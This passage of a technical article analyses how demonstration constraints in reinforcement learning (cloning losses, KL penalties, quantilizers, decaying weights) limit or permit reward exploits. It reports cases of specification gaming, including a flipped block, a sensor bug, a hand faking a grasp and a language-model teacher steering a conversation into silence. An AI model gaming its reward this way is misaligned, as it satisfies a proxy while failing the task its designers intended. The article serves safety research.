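# Loosening demonstration constraints once a learning agent surpasses its demonstrators

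## Why agents are tied to demonstrations and why the tie is loosened

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game, a simulator or the physical world, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers often record people doing the task and add a demonstration constraint, which is a term or rule in the training that keeps the agent close to what those people did. The constraint usually speeds up learning a great deal, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the people it copies, so many training methods weaken it as the agent gets better. An agent free to depart from the demonstrations can find better ways of doing the task, but it can also find ways to score well without doing the task.

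### The parts of the training, on a block-stacking robot

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up blocks from random places on a table and stack them into a tower. Fifty times a second, the agent receives the positions of the objects (the state) and outputs four numbers (the action): three for where the gripper should go and one for how far apart its fingers should be. The agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, is a neural network. In the strictest version of the task, the reward is 1 when every block is within 5 cm of its target and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that almost everything the arm can do gets a reward of 0.

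The agent tries to maximize its total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. In this experiment each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98, so a reward that arrives 100 steps later, the time limit for stacking three blocks, counts for about 13 percent of its value. Since most of the reward lies in the future, the agent needs a second network, the critic, to estimate it. For a state s and an action a, the critic outputs a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward it predicts if the agent takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards. After each step, training moves Q(s, a) towards the reward received plus 0.98 times the Q-value of the next step. Training then shifts the policy network, or actor, towards actions with higher Q-values.

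Demonstrations are recorded pairs of states and actions. Nair's team recorded 100 of them by steering the simulated arm in virtual reality. The plainest way to use such data is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. The behaviour cloning loss measures how badly it does so:

L_BC = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here sᵢ is a recorded state, aᵢ is the demonstrator's action in it, and π(sᵢ) is the action the policy would take. Nair and colleagues combined cloning with reinforcement learning by training the actor to increase λ₁J − λ₂L_BC, where J is the critic's estimate of the expected total reward. When the imitation weight λ₂ is zero, the actor is trained only to increase that estimate, and as λ₂ grows, the actor copies the demonstrator more closely.

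Some policies output a probability for each possible action, and for these engineers often use a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). It measures the agent's distance from another policy, the reference policy, which is often a model trained on the demonstrations. In a given state the distance is

D_KL = Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

summed over the actions a, and training subtracts β times this distance from the objective. The KL coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference. Suppose the reference policy, faced with a block, grasps it 95 percent of the time and pushes it 5 percent of the time. An agent that always pushes has a distance of ln(1/0.05), about 3.0, and with β = 0.1 it pays 0.3 units of reward for the habit. It will push anyway if pushing earns more than 0.3 extra. Unlike the behaviour cloning loss, which applies only in recorded states,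 this charge can apply in any state the agent reaches.

### Two jobs

The first job of a demonstration constraint is to guide exploration. An arm that moves at random almost never grasps a block, let alone stacks two, so under a sparse reward the agent sees an unbroken run of zeros and the critic has nothing to learn from. The success rates that Nair and colleagues measured under the sparse reward show how much demonstrations help:

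| Training method | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 65% | 1% |
| Behaviour cloning first, then reinforcement learning with no tie | 65% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstration data and a behaviour cloning loss throughout | 99% | 99% |

Cloning alone fails on the longer task because a small error takes the agent to a state that no demonstrator visited, and the policy has no data on how to get back. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the method's main weakness. The third row is more surprising, since that agent starts as a competent copy and then practises. But its critic starts untrained, and within the first round of updates, training the actor on the critic's worthless estimates erases what the actor had copied. A good starting point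 is therefore not enough here, and the agent has to stay tied to the demonstrations while the critic learns.

Demonstrations begin to help long before the agent earns any reward. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) compared agents trained with and without demonstrations in a simulated 3D world. When the task was to push a block onto a sensor, the agent without demonstrations wandered the room roughly at random. The agent with demonstrations spent its time near the relevant objects and moved the blocks far more often, even before it could solve the task regularly.

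Recent work on physical robots supports the same conclusion. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and learns mostly from human demonstrations. They trained a small actor to refine the model's proposed movements, with a penalty β‖a − ã‖² on the distance between the actor's movement a and the proposal ã. In their tests on plugging in an Ethernet cable, setting β to zero reduced performance more than any other change they tried. They attribute the drop to exploration, because without the penalty the actor must search the whole 140-dimensional space of movements with only the critic to guide it.

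The second job of the constraint is to keep the agent near behaviour that people have demonstrated. Zare's survey describes a family of imitation methods that confine an agent to regions the demonstrations cover, and recommends them where safety constraints must hold, as in healthcare, driving and industrial processes. One system in that family learns to recognize likely failure states, then stops the robot or resets it to a familiar configuration. These methods aim to avoid states in which a cloned policy has not learned what to do. The same restriction also discourages strange behaviour that the reward would favour, because the demonstrations contain information about what the engineer wants that the reward function omits. If no demonstrator ever knocks a block over to gain reward, a policy that stays close to the demonstrations will seldom do so, even if the engineer never thought to forbid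 it.

These jobs end at different times. The agent no longer needs guidance for exploration once it reliably finds reward and the critic has learned from that reward. The need to stay near human behaviour remains, and may well grow, because a more capable agent is better at finding any mistakes in the reward.

Engineering papers mostly use demonstrations to speed up learning, and they judge removing the tie by its effect on learning too. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025) use demonstrations to accelerate learning and ask when they stop helping. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) dropped the KL penalty when training a vision-language-action model because training without a reference policy is faster and takes less memory, and because the penalty can limit exploration of new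 behaviours. They did not consider whether the penalty might have offered some protection. A partial exception is *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robotics paper that uses an imitation policy as a source of extra reward and reports both faster early learning and fewer measured safety violations.

### The ceiling

Engineers loosen the constraint, despite its benefits, because a constant behaviour cloning loss restricts an agent that has surpassed its demonstrators as strongly as it restricts a beginner. Nair and colleagues write that this loss "prevents the learned policy from improving significantly beyond the demonstration policy".

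A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose the demonstrators lower each block at 10 cm per second and the best speed is 20. Let the critic's estimate fall off as k(a − 20)² when the speed a departs from the best one, and let the cloning loss charge w(a − 10)². The actor settles where the two pulls balance:

a = (20k + 10w) / (k + w)

The agent lowers the block at 15 cm per second when the weights are equal, and at 12.5 when w is three times k. More practice does not help, because the critic is already accurate and the actor already optimizes its combined objective. Only a smaller w moves the speed closer to 20 cm per second.

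How much this matters depends on the demonstrators, because an agent that copies them faithfully also copies their failures. Nair's team discarded more than half of their recordings because they had knocked the tower over when letting go of a block, and the recordings they kept still included dropped blocks. In a separate task, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

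A penalty for departing from the demonstrations limits how far an agent can surpass them, but it doesn't prevent improvement. Xu and colleagues kept their penalty on, and half of the trained robot's attempts at the insertion itself were still faster than every demonstration by the experts who had steered it by hand. Under such a penalty, a departure is worthwhile whenever the critic predicts a large enough gain, and a squared penalty is small for small changes to a good movement. On the same task, they also tested a method with a tighter constraint, which limited the robot to movements that the original model can generate. It reached a similar success rate but gained much less speed.

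### What "surpassing the demonstrator" measures

The proxy reward is the reward an agent trains on. The true reward is the designer's measure of success, which nobody may have written down. The two often agree on ordinary behaviour but diverge on unusual behaviour. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes another block-stacking experiment, in which the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A strategy that scores high on the proxy reward and low on the true reward is an exploit, and using one is called specification gaming or reward hacking.

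One response is mild optimization, which means designing an agent to do better on its objective without pushing the objective to its extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, describes one version, the quantilizer, which picks at random among good-enough actions from a trusted source, so that the most extreme options become unlikely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the hope behind such designs to the intuition that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the behaviour the designer wants. The report expresses scepticism about them as a safety measure, since holding the agent back in everything it does greatly reduces performance. A demonstration constraint is a related practical technique, because it penalizes the agent for moving away from what people do.

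An agent is normally judged to have surpassed its demonstrators if R(agent) > R(demonstrators), where R is the proxy reward. This test doesn't show whether the true reward, U, has gone up or down. Gulcehre's team encountered this problem in a task where the demonstrators propped open a door by stacking two objects against a wall sensor. The agent instead found a bug that kept the sensor active after the object had lost contact with it, and collected the same prize. Gulcehre and colleagues mention the bug as an example of a "desirable property" of their method, the ability to outperform demonstrators and discover strategies they didn't know.

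Krakovna and colleagues point out that a loophole is as good as any other solution when the aim is to test whether an algorithm can maximize a given reward, but becomes a problem when someone wants the agent to do the intended task, such as stacking blocks. They add that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate inspired solutions from degenerate ones.

The robot that Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty falls somewhere in the middle of that spectrum. Every demonstration showed the arm grasping a can, lifting it and setting it down beside a pot. After training, the robot instead pushed the can across the table, which earned the same reward. Success on this task rose from 28 to 61 percent. This is clearly an improvement if only the can's position matters, but probably not if the can is open and full. The reward is the same in both cases.

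Having a person judge each attempt helps, but it does not remove the gap between what is rewarded and what is intended. Xu's robot learned from a supervisor's verdict of success or failure, and its new technique of pressing and wiggling the connector seems to be real skill. But Krakovna's team describe an agent that learned from human feedback to hover its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

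### Ways of loosening the tie

Engineers have five main ways of weakening a demonstration constraint:

- **By elapsed time.** The imitation weight shrinks on a schedule fixed in advance, whether or not the demonstrations are still useful.
- **By measured progress.** The weight falls once the agent reaches some mark, such as reliable contact with the object in *EaDex* (2026), or a time or performance threshold in *UniBYD* (2025), both of them systems for training robot hands.
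- **By comparing actions.** A Q-filter applies the behaviour cloning loss only in states where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the agent's own.
- **By lowering the KL coefficient.** Reducing β makes each departure from the reference policy cheaper, and setting it to zero makes departures free.
- **By moving the reference policy.** The penalty keeps its strength, but at intervals the agent's current policy replaces the old reference (a reference reset), so the agent can travel a long way in small steps.

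Progress marks and action comparisons usually rely on the proxy reward or a critic trained on it. An agent that has found an exploit can therefore loosen its constraint in the same way as one that has learned to stack blocks better than people do.

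## How protection against exploits shrinks as the constraint weakens

Under a KL penalty, a high enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for any action that the reference policy sometimes takes. A short calculation shows how likely each action becomes as the penalty weight β falls, and why a rare exploit can dominate the agent's behavior before the agent has improved much on its demonstrators.

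### The policy that a KL penalty favours

Take a single decision with a few possible actions. The reference policy takes action a with probability π₀(a), and the action earns proxy reward R(a). Training looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a)R(a) − β Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/π₀(a)]

while adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a paper on training language models, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an extra unknown that enforces the adding-up condition. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

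R(a) − β(ln [π(a)/π₀(a)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(a), and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into one constant Z, gives

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

The best policy under the penalty is therefore the demonstrators' mix of actions, reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A large β barely changes the mix. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the action with the highest proxy reward among those the reference policy ever takes. An action with π₀(a) = 0 keeps zero probability for any positive β.

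Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, states the result:

π(x)/π(y) = [π₀(x)/π₀(y)] · exp([R(x) − R(y)]/β)

Suppose x earns more than y but is rarer in the demonstrations. The two become equally likely when the right-hand side equals 1, which happens at

β = [R(x) − R(y)] / ln [π₀(y)/π₀(x)]

When β is below this value, x is more common than y. Rarity is a weak defence because the crossover value depends only on its logarithm. If x goes from a thousand times rarer than y to a million times rarer, the crossover value only halves, and doubling the reward advantage of x brings it back to where it was.

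*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for whole episodes in an environment without randomness, with the episode's total reward in place of R(a). An "action" below can therefore mean either a single action or a complete way of doing the task.

### A worked example

Suppose demonstrators stacking blocks do it in an ordinary way 89.9 percent of the time and skilfully 10 percent of the time. In the remaining 0.1 percent they happen to do something that fools the reward, such as turning a block over. The proxy rewards for ordinary play, skilled play and the exploit are 1, 2 and 5. The true rewards are 1, 2 and −5. The formula then gives these policies:

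| | Ordinary | Skilled | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| β = 2 | 83.9% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| β = 1 | 73.4% | 22.2% | 4.5% | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.5 | 19.5% | 16.0% | 64.5% | 3.74 | −2.71 |

The mean proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so an engineer watching it would see steady progress. The mean true reward peaks near β = 2.3, only 0.02 above the demonstrators' reward. Below about β = 1.45 the agent does worse than the demonstrators, although at that point it uses the exploit in only 1.4 percent of attempts.

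The crossover formula shows that no value of β works well here, because none makes skilled play the most common action. As β falls, the exploit overtakes skilled play at 3/ln(100), about 0.65, and ordinary play at 4/ln(899), about 0.59. Skilled play overtakes ordinary play only at 1/ln(8.99), about 0.455, and by then the exploit is far more common than either.

The result changes if the exploit is rarer. If demonstrators hit it once in a million attempts, it becomes more common than skilled play only when β falls to about 0.26, so skilled play is the most common action between 0.26 and 0.455. The exploit can still do harm in this range. At β = 0.35, the agent plays skilfully 64 percent of the time and exploits 3.4 percent of the time, for a mean true reward of 1.44. At β = 0.3, it exploits 14 percent of the time, and the mean true reward is below the demonstrators' level.

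With these rewards, the window exists only if the exploit is rarer than about 1 in 7,300. The requirement tightens rapidly as the exploit's proxy reward rises. If that reward were 12 instead of 5, the exploit would have to be rarer than about 1 in 35 billion.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ran into the same difficulty in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* when they trained a language model with a constant KL penalty. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the agent never started learning, so they switched to a hard limit on the total KL divergence.

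Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all its probability on that strategy. They were studying how language models lose variety in their reasoning methods, but the mathematics also applies to exploits. In the worked example, the exploit has over 99 percent of the probability by the time β falls to 0.3.

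The formula also describes the best of all conceivable policies, which a real network may not be able to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the network can't, training at small β will push it towards a handful of high-reward outputs, even where the formula's optimum would keep many. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction. If it is right, trained agents may concentrate on fewer outputs at small β than the calculation suggests.

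A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either if the proxy reward can have enormous errors. If demonstrators hit an exploit once in a million attempts and it earns a proxy reward of 10,000, an agent that uses it 1 percent of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.08 but gains about 100 in mean proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose extreme values are not rare enough to offset their size, and concludes that KL penalties do not control them. Capping the proxy reward prevents this failure. If it were capped at 2 in the worked example, the exploit would stay a hundred times rarer than skilled play at every β.

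### Quantilizers limit how common an action can become

A KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more often the agent takes an action than its demonstrators did. In the example, the exploit becomes about 7 times more likely at β = 2, 45 times at β = 1 and 645 times at β = 0.5. A higher proxy reward would raise all three numbers.

The quantilizer in Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* limits in advance how much likelier any action can become than it was under the demonstrators. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people take weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from the kept actions in their original proportions. Since the kept probability is rescaled from q to 1, no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier.

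The same limit applies to harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution. For q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times. The limit holds for any non-negative costs, so the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

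In the worked example the quantilizer does much better than the KL penalty, for a while:

| q | Ordinary | Skilled | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the demonstrators) | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 20% | 0.2% | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | −5.00 |

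The quantilizer does better than the KL-penalized agent because it uses only the ranking of the rewards. The exploit's proxy reward of 5 ranks it first, and a reward of 5,000 would also rank it first. At β = 1, the KL-penalized agent exploits 4.5 percent of the time. A quantilizer that exploits equally often spends the rest of its time on skilled play, so its mean true reward is 1.69, compared with 0.95 for the KL-penalized agent.

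Annealing q, as engineers do with β, still weakens the guarantee until it is gone. The policy would be excellent at q = 0.1, but by the end it would only use the exploit. The mean proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't show the engineer when to stop. The right q depends on how often demonstrators hit the exploit, which the engineer usually doesn't know. If they had hit it 2 percent of the time, the policy at q = 0.1 would already use it in one attempt out of five.

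MIRI lists two other weaknesses of quantilizers. They do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. In such settings, even a small multiple of the harm expected from the demonstrators may be too much.

### What demonstrations can guarantee

How far an agent can safely depart from its demonstrators depends on what the proxy reward leaves out. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) formalizes this as a "robust reward problem". The true reward is the sum of an explicit part, the proxy reward the agent receives, and an implicit part that the designer never wrote down. The agent knows the available actions, the explicit reward, the distribution of the demonstrators' actions, and a set of implicit rewards that might apply. It must find the strategy with the best worst case over that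 set.

If the implicit reward could be anything, no strategy would have an acceptable worst case. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrations are k-adequate, which means that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrators' actions. In other words, a teacher may forget to mention a rule but must then follow it when showing the task. In the worked example, the implicit reward is 0 for both kinds of honest stacking and −10 for the exploit. It averages −0.01, so the demonstrations are k-adequate with k = 0.01.

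Carey's theorems (5 to 10 in his paper, the first two extending Taylor's results) cover three cases:

| What the proxy reward may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses of any size, but benefits only up to c per action | A quantilizer, with a suitable q |
| Benefits of any size, but losses only up to c per action | Pure optimization or pure imitation, whichever has the higher guarantee |
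| Losses and benefits of any size | Pure imitation |

Theorem 5, which covers the top row, states that a quantilizer's mean true reward is at least its mean proxy reward minus k/q minus c(1/q − 1). When c is zero, meaning that the proxy reward never underrates an action, only k/q is subtracted. In the worked example with q = 0.1, the lower bound is 2.03 − 0.1 = 1.93. The quantilizer's actual mean true reward is also 1.93, because the example puts all the hidden loss on the action with the highest proxy reward.

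If actions can have up to 0.5 of benefit that the proxy reward misses, the guarantee at q = 0.1 falls by another 4.5, to −2.57. This is because unseen benefits in the demonstrators' ordinary behaviour could offset a much larger unseen loss elsewhere in their behaviour, so the average over the demonstrations would look just as good. An agent that drops the ordinary behaviour would lose those benefits but still incur the loss.

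Theorem 6 shows that no strategy has a better guarantee than the quantilizer if the largest factor by which it raises any action's probability is the same. It also shows that a strategy has no guarantee if it puts any probability on an action the demonstrators never take, since that action could carry the hidden loss.

In the middle row, where hidden losses have a limit, Theorem 7 guarantees that pure optimization gets at least the highest proxy reward minus c, and that pure imitation gets at least the demonstrators' mean proxy reward minus k. By Theorem 8, no mixture has a better guarantee than the better of these two. With the rewards in the example, pure optimization has the better guarantee if no hidden loss can exceed about 3.9, and pure imitation does otherwise. The exploit's hidden loss is 10, so pure imitation has the better guarantee here.

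When hidden losses and hidden benefits can both be of any size, only imitation is safe. Theorem 9 guarantees that imitation earns at least the demonstrators' mean proxy reward minus k. Theorem 10 shows that any other strategy, however close to the demonstrators', can do arbitrarily badly. Such a strategy must take some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often, and the first may carry a hidden loss while the second carries a hidden benefit that balances it.

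Deciding which row fits a real task takes judgement. The top row applies when the designer's reward includes everything worth gaining but may leave out some things worth avoiding. That may be roughly true for a warehouse robot, but it is less plausible where demonstrators take precautions, such as checking a grip, whose value the reward never includes.

Carey applies the theorems to the methods engineers use. All the published algorithms he knew of used a weighted sum of an imitation term and a reinforcement learning term, including the method of Nair and colleagues, which uses a Q-filter. He notes that these methods were not designed to handle errors in the reward and can suffer arbitrarily large losses when used for that purpose. When actions are continuous, an agent that settles on a single best action chooses one that has zero probability under the demonstrators, so Theorem 6 gives no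 guarantee for it.

This is a very strict standard. It counts lowering a block at 10.01 cm per second as an undemonstrated action if the demonstrators used 10, with no allowance for similar actions having similar effects. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers also beat pure optimizers even on tasks where his theorems gave no guarantee. Still, the theorems show that the protection in a weighted sum comes from an assumption the engineer has to supply about what lies near the demonstrations.

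### Recorded states and visited states

The calculations so far assume that the constraint applies whenever the agent chooses an action. A behaviour cloning loss applies only at recorded states. If the agent leaves the demonstrators' route, the loss penalises the action that took it off the route but none of the actions that follow. Those later actions are constrained only by whatever the network generalises from similar recorded states.

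Within the recorded states, too, a cloning loss protects against exploits less well than a KL penalty does. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual cloning loss is −Σ π₀(a) ln π(a). It grows when the agent stops doing what the demonstrators did. It has no separate charge for doing something they never did. Maximizing the mean reward minus w times this loss gives

π(a) = w · π₀(a) / (λ − R(a))

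where λ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the rewards from the worked example and w = 1, the exploit gets 74 percent of the probability, against 4.5 percent under a KL penalty with β = 1. The figure is still 74 percent if the demonstrators never used the exploit at all, a case in which the KL penalty would rule it out. Only a weight above about 3.9 keeps an undemonstrated exploit at zero, and from there its share grows in a straight line as the weight decays.

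A KL penalty applies in the states the agent actually visits, where the reference policy must predict what a demonstrator would do, often without any relevant recordings. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined reference policies cloned from demonstrations of locomotion and of tasks with a robotic hand, such as opening a door. These policies output a mean action μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀ that represents their uncertainty. The uncertainty should grow away from the demonstrations, but in the cloned networks it shrank almost to zero.

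The penalty for departing from the reference policy becomes very large when the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, is far too small. For an agent with mean action μ, the KL divergence contains the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²), where μ₀ is the reference's mean action. A departure of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty when σ₀ is 0.1 and 50 when σ₀ is 0.01. The penalty is then strongest where the reference is least reliable, and Rudner and colleagues found that learning became slow and unstable. When they replaced the reference's network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, the agents learned much better.

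The repair has a drawback that their paper, which is about learning speed, does not discuss. When σ₀ is 1, the penalty for the same departure is 0.005, so a reference policy with high uncertainty in unfamiliar states hardly constrains the agent there.

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealized imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that predicts the same behavior until some event that has never happened before, and reward-maximizing behavior after it. The recordings fit both equally well because they don't contain the event. The variant's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it some weight. An agent can therefore wait for a simple new event and then switch to near-optimal reward-seeking, with a total KL divergence from the imitator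 that depends on the length of the extra program. If the extra program takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a relative weight of at least about one in a million, and the total KL divergence is about 14 nats.

According to the same paper, more demonstrations barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up. Real networks are not ideal imitators, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Part of the argument still does, because the cloned reference policy alone could produce the 0.1 percent in the worked example. If people never use the exploit and the network gives it a probability of 0.001, the cloning loss rises by only about 0.001, too little to notice in training. At β = 0.5, that error is enough for the agent to use the exploit most of the time.

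Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator would give it. The policy asks a person for help when the models disagree. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a KL limit measured from this policy is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the policy.

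### How small departures add up over an episode

For policies that choose one step at a time, the KL divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so small departures can add up to a large one. Shifting a choice from 50–50 to 72–28 adds 0.1 to the divergence, and a robot that does this at each of 100 steps accumulates a divergence of 10. That is also enough for a policy to always show a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 22,000 episodes.

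Suppose demonstrators nudge a block left or right equally often, 1 cm at a time, and 20 nudges to the right in a row push it off the table. The reference policy does this in about one in a million sequences of 20 nudges. An agent that always nudges right only doubles the probability of a common, harmless action at each step. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at every step could do the same, because it can double the probability of an action at each step and so make a sequence of 20 actions about a million times more likely.

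*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step tasks and shows that the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one. It assumes that costs are independent across steps. That assumption fails in the nudging example, where the harm comes entirely from the combination of steps. Applying one quantilizer to whole episodes would keep the original limit, but the designer would have to sample and rank complete episodes.

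An agent can also use most of its allowed divergence from the reference policy early on. Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher in a conversation, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. The reference policy was the original model, Mixtral, trained to predict text. They limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the conversation had fallen silent, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10, the agent partly succeeded in doing the same.

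Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the agent with a limit of 20 in 89 percent of pairs. It rated the agent with a limit of 10 above the agent with a limit of 20 in 82 percent. The tighter limit gave some protection, but even that agent lost to the original model in 85 percent of pairs.

When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the limit on total divergence the same, the average divergence per token fell. But silence became no rarer with a limit of 10, and it became more frequent with a limit of 20. They advise engineers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

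With a penalty in place of a hard limit, longer episodes make such an exploit more attractive. Suppose entering it adds a one-time divergence of 14, after which the agent earns an extra 0.1 at every step. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 7, which the agent recovers after 70 steps if later rewards count in full. With the discount of 0.98 per step that Nair and colleagues used, the extra reward totals at most 5, so the agent never recovers the penalty. At β = 0.3 the penalty is 4.2, which the discounted extra reward can exceed.

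## Imitation weights that decay with time or progress

The calculations so far assume the engineer picks the strength of the constraint once. In practice, a rule usually lowers it during training, either as time passes or as the agent makes progress.

### A weight that halves on a schedule

In robotics, the practice of decaying imitation weights goes back to demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), which Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017). They trained a simulated five-fingered hand to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen, open a latched door and hammer in a nail, using 25 successful demonstrations per task. People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality for every task except turning the pen, which was difficult without a sense of touch. For that task, the demonstrations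 came from an agent already trained on a hand-tuned reward.

DAPG starts with behaviour cloning. The cloned policies usually failed: in the hammering task they could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Reinforcement learning then takes over. In each round the agent makes 200 attempts of two seconds each, and training changes the policy network in the direction

g = Σ_attempts ∇ln π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ_demonstrations ∇ln π(a|s) · w

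The term ∇ln π(a|s) is the change to the network that makes action a more likely in state s. A(s, a) is the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the total reward the agent expects from that state on average. The sum over the agent's own attempts therefore favours actions that turned out better than expected. The sum over demonstrations favours whatever the demonstrator did, with the same weight w for every recorded action:

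w = λ₀ · λ₁ᵏ · (largest advantage in the current attempts)

k counts the rounds. Rajeswaran and colleagues used λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95 throughout, and report that performance is not very sensitive to either. With these values, the scheduled part of the weight halves every 13.5 rounds and falls to a tenth of its starting value after 45. They justify the decay by arguing that the demonstrators' actions are at least as good as the agent's early in training, but that later the two are comparable and the imitation term would only bias the learning, though the scheduled part decays whether or not the agent has caught up.

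The largest advantage is included to put the imitation term on the same scale as the reward term, so w doesn't depend only on time. A sudden discovery raises the largest advantage and briefly strengthens imitation, which could in principle hold back an exploit. The worked example in the previous section suggests that this effect wouldn't last long. An agent that still behaves like the demonstrators there has a mean proxy reward of 1.10, so stumbling on the exploit gives an advantage of 3.9 and, in the first round, a weight of 0.39. Keeping an undemonstrated exploit at zero probability took a weight of about 3.9, ten times as much. As the agent uses the exploit more often, its expected reward rises, so the advantage shrinks and w shrinks with it, even before the schedule has any effect.

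DAPG is very effective for its intended purpose. The table compares the training each method needed to reach 90 percent success. DAPG received a reward only for completing the task, while plain reinforcement learning received a shaped reward, which the researchers had tuned by hand to credit intermediate steps. The last column applies the published decay rate to DAPG's number of rounds.

| Task | DAPG | Plain reinforcement learning | Scheduled weight left when DAPG reached 90% |
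|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a ball | 52 rounds (5.8 hours) | 880 rounds (98 hours) | 7% |
| Hammering | 55 rounds (6.1 hours) | 448 rounds (50 hours) | 6% |
| Opening a door | 42 rounds (4.7 hours) | 146 rounds (16 hours) | 12% |
| Turning a pen | 30 rounds (3.3 hours) | 864 rounds (96 hours) | 21% |

The hours are simulated robot time. Without the shaped reward, the robot never learned three of the tasks through plain reinforcement learning and needed 2,900 rounds to learn the pen task.

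The schedule thus removes most of the imitation weight by the time the agent is competent, and nearly all of it soon afterwards. But these results do not show that the decay helped, because Rajeswaran and colleagues did not run DAPG with a constant weight. Others adopted the method anyway, including *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022), which uses DAPG for its simplicity and speed and describes the weight as decaying to zero over training.

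### Limiting the pull of the demonstrations

Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*, did test what happens when the influence of the demonstrations stays constant. Their method, LOGO (Learning Online with Guidance Offline), has no imitation weight. It alternates between two updates:

1. Starting from the current policy, find the policy with the highest expected advantage among those within a KL divergence of δ.
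2. Starting from the result, find the policy closest to the demonstrators among those within a KL divergence of δₖ.

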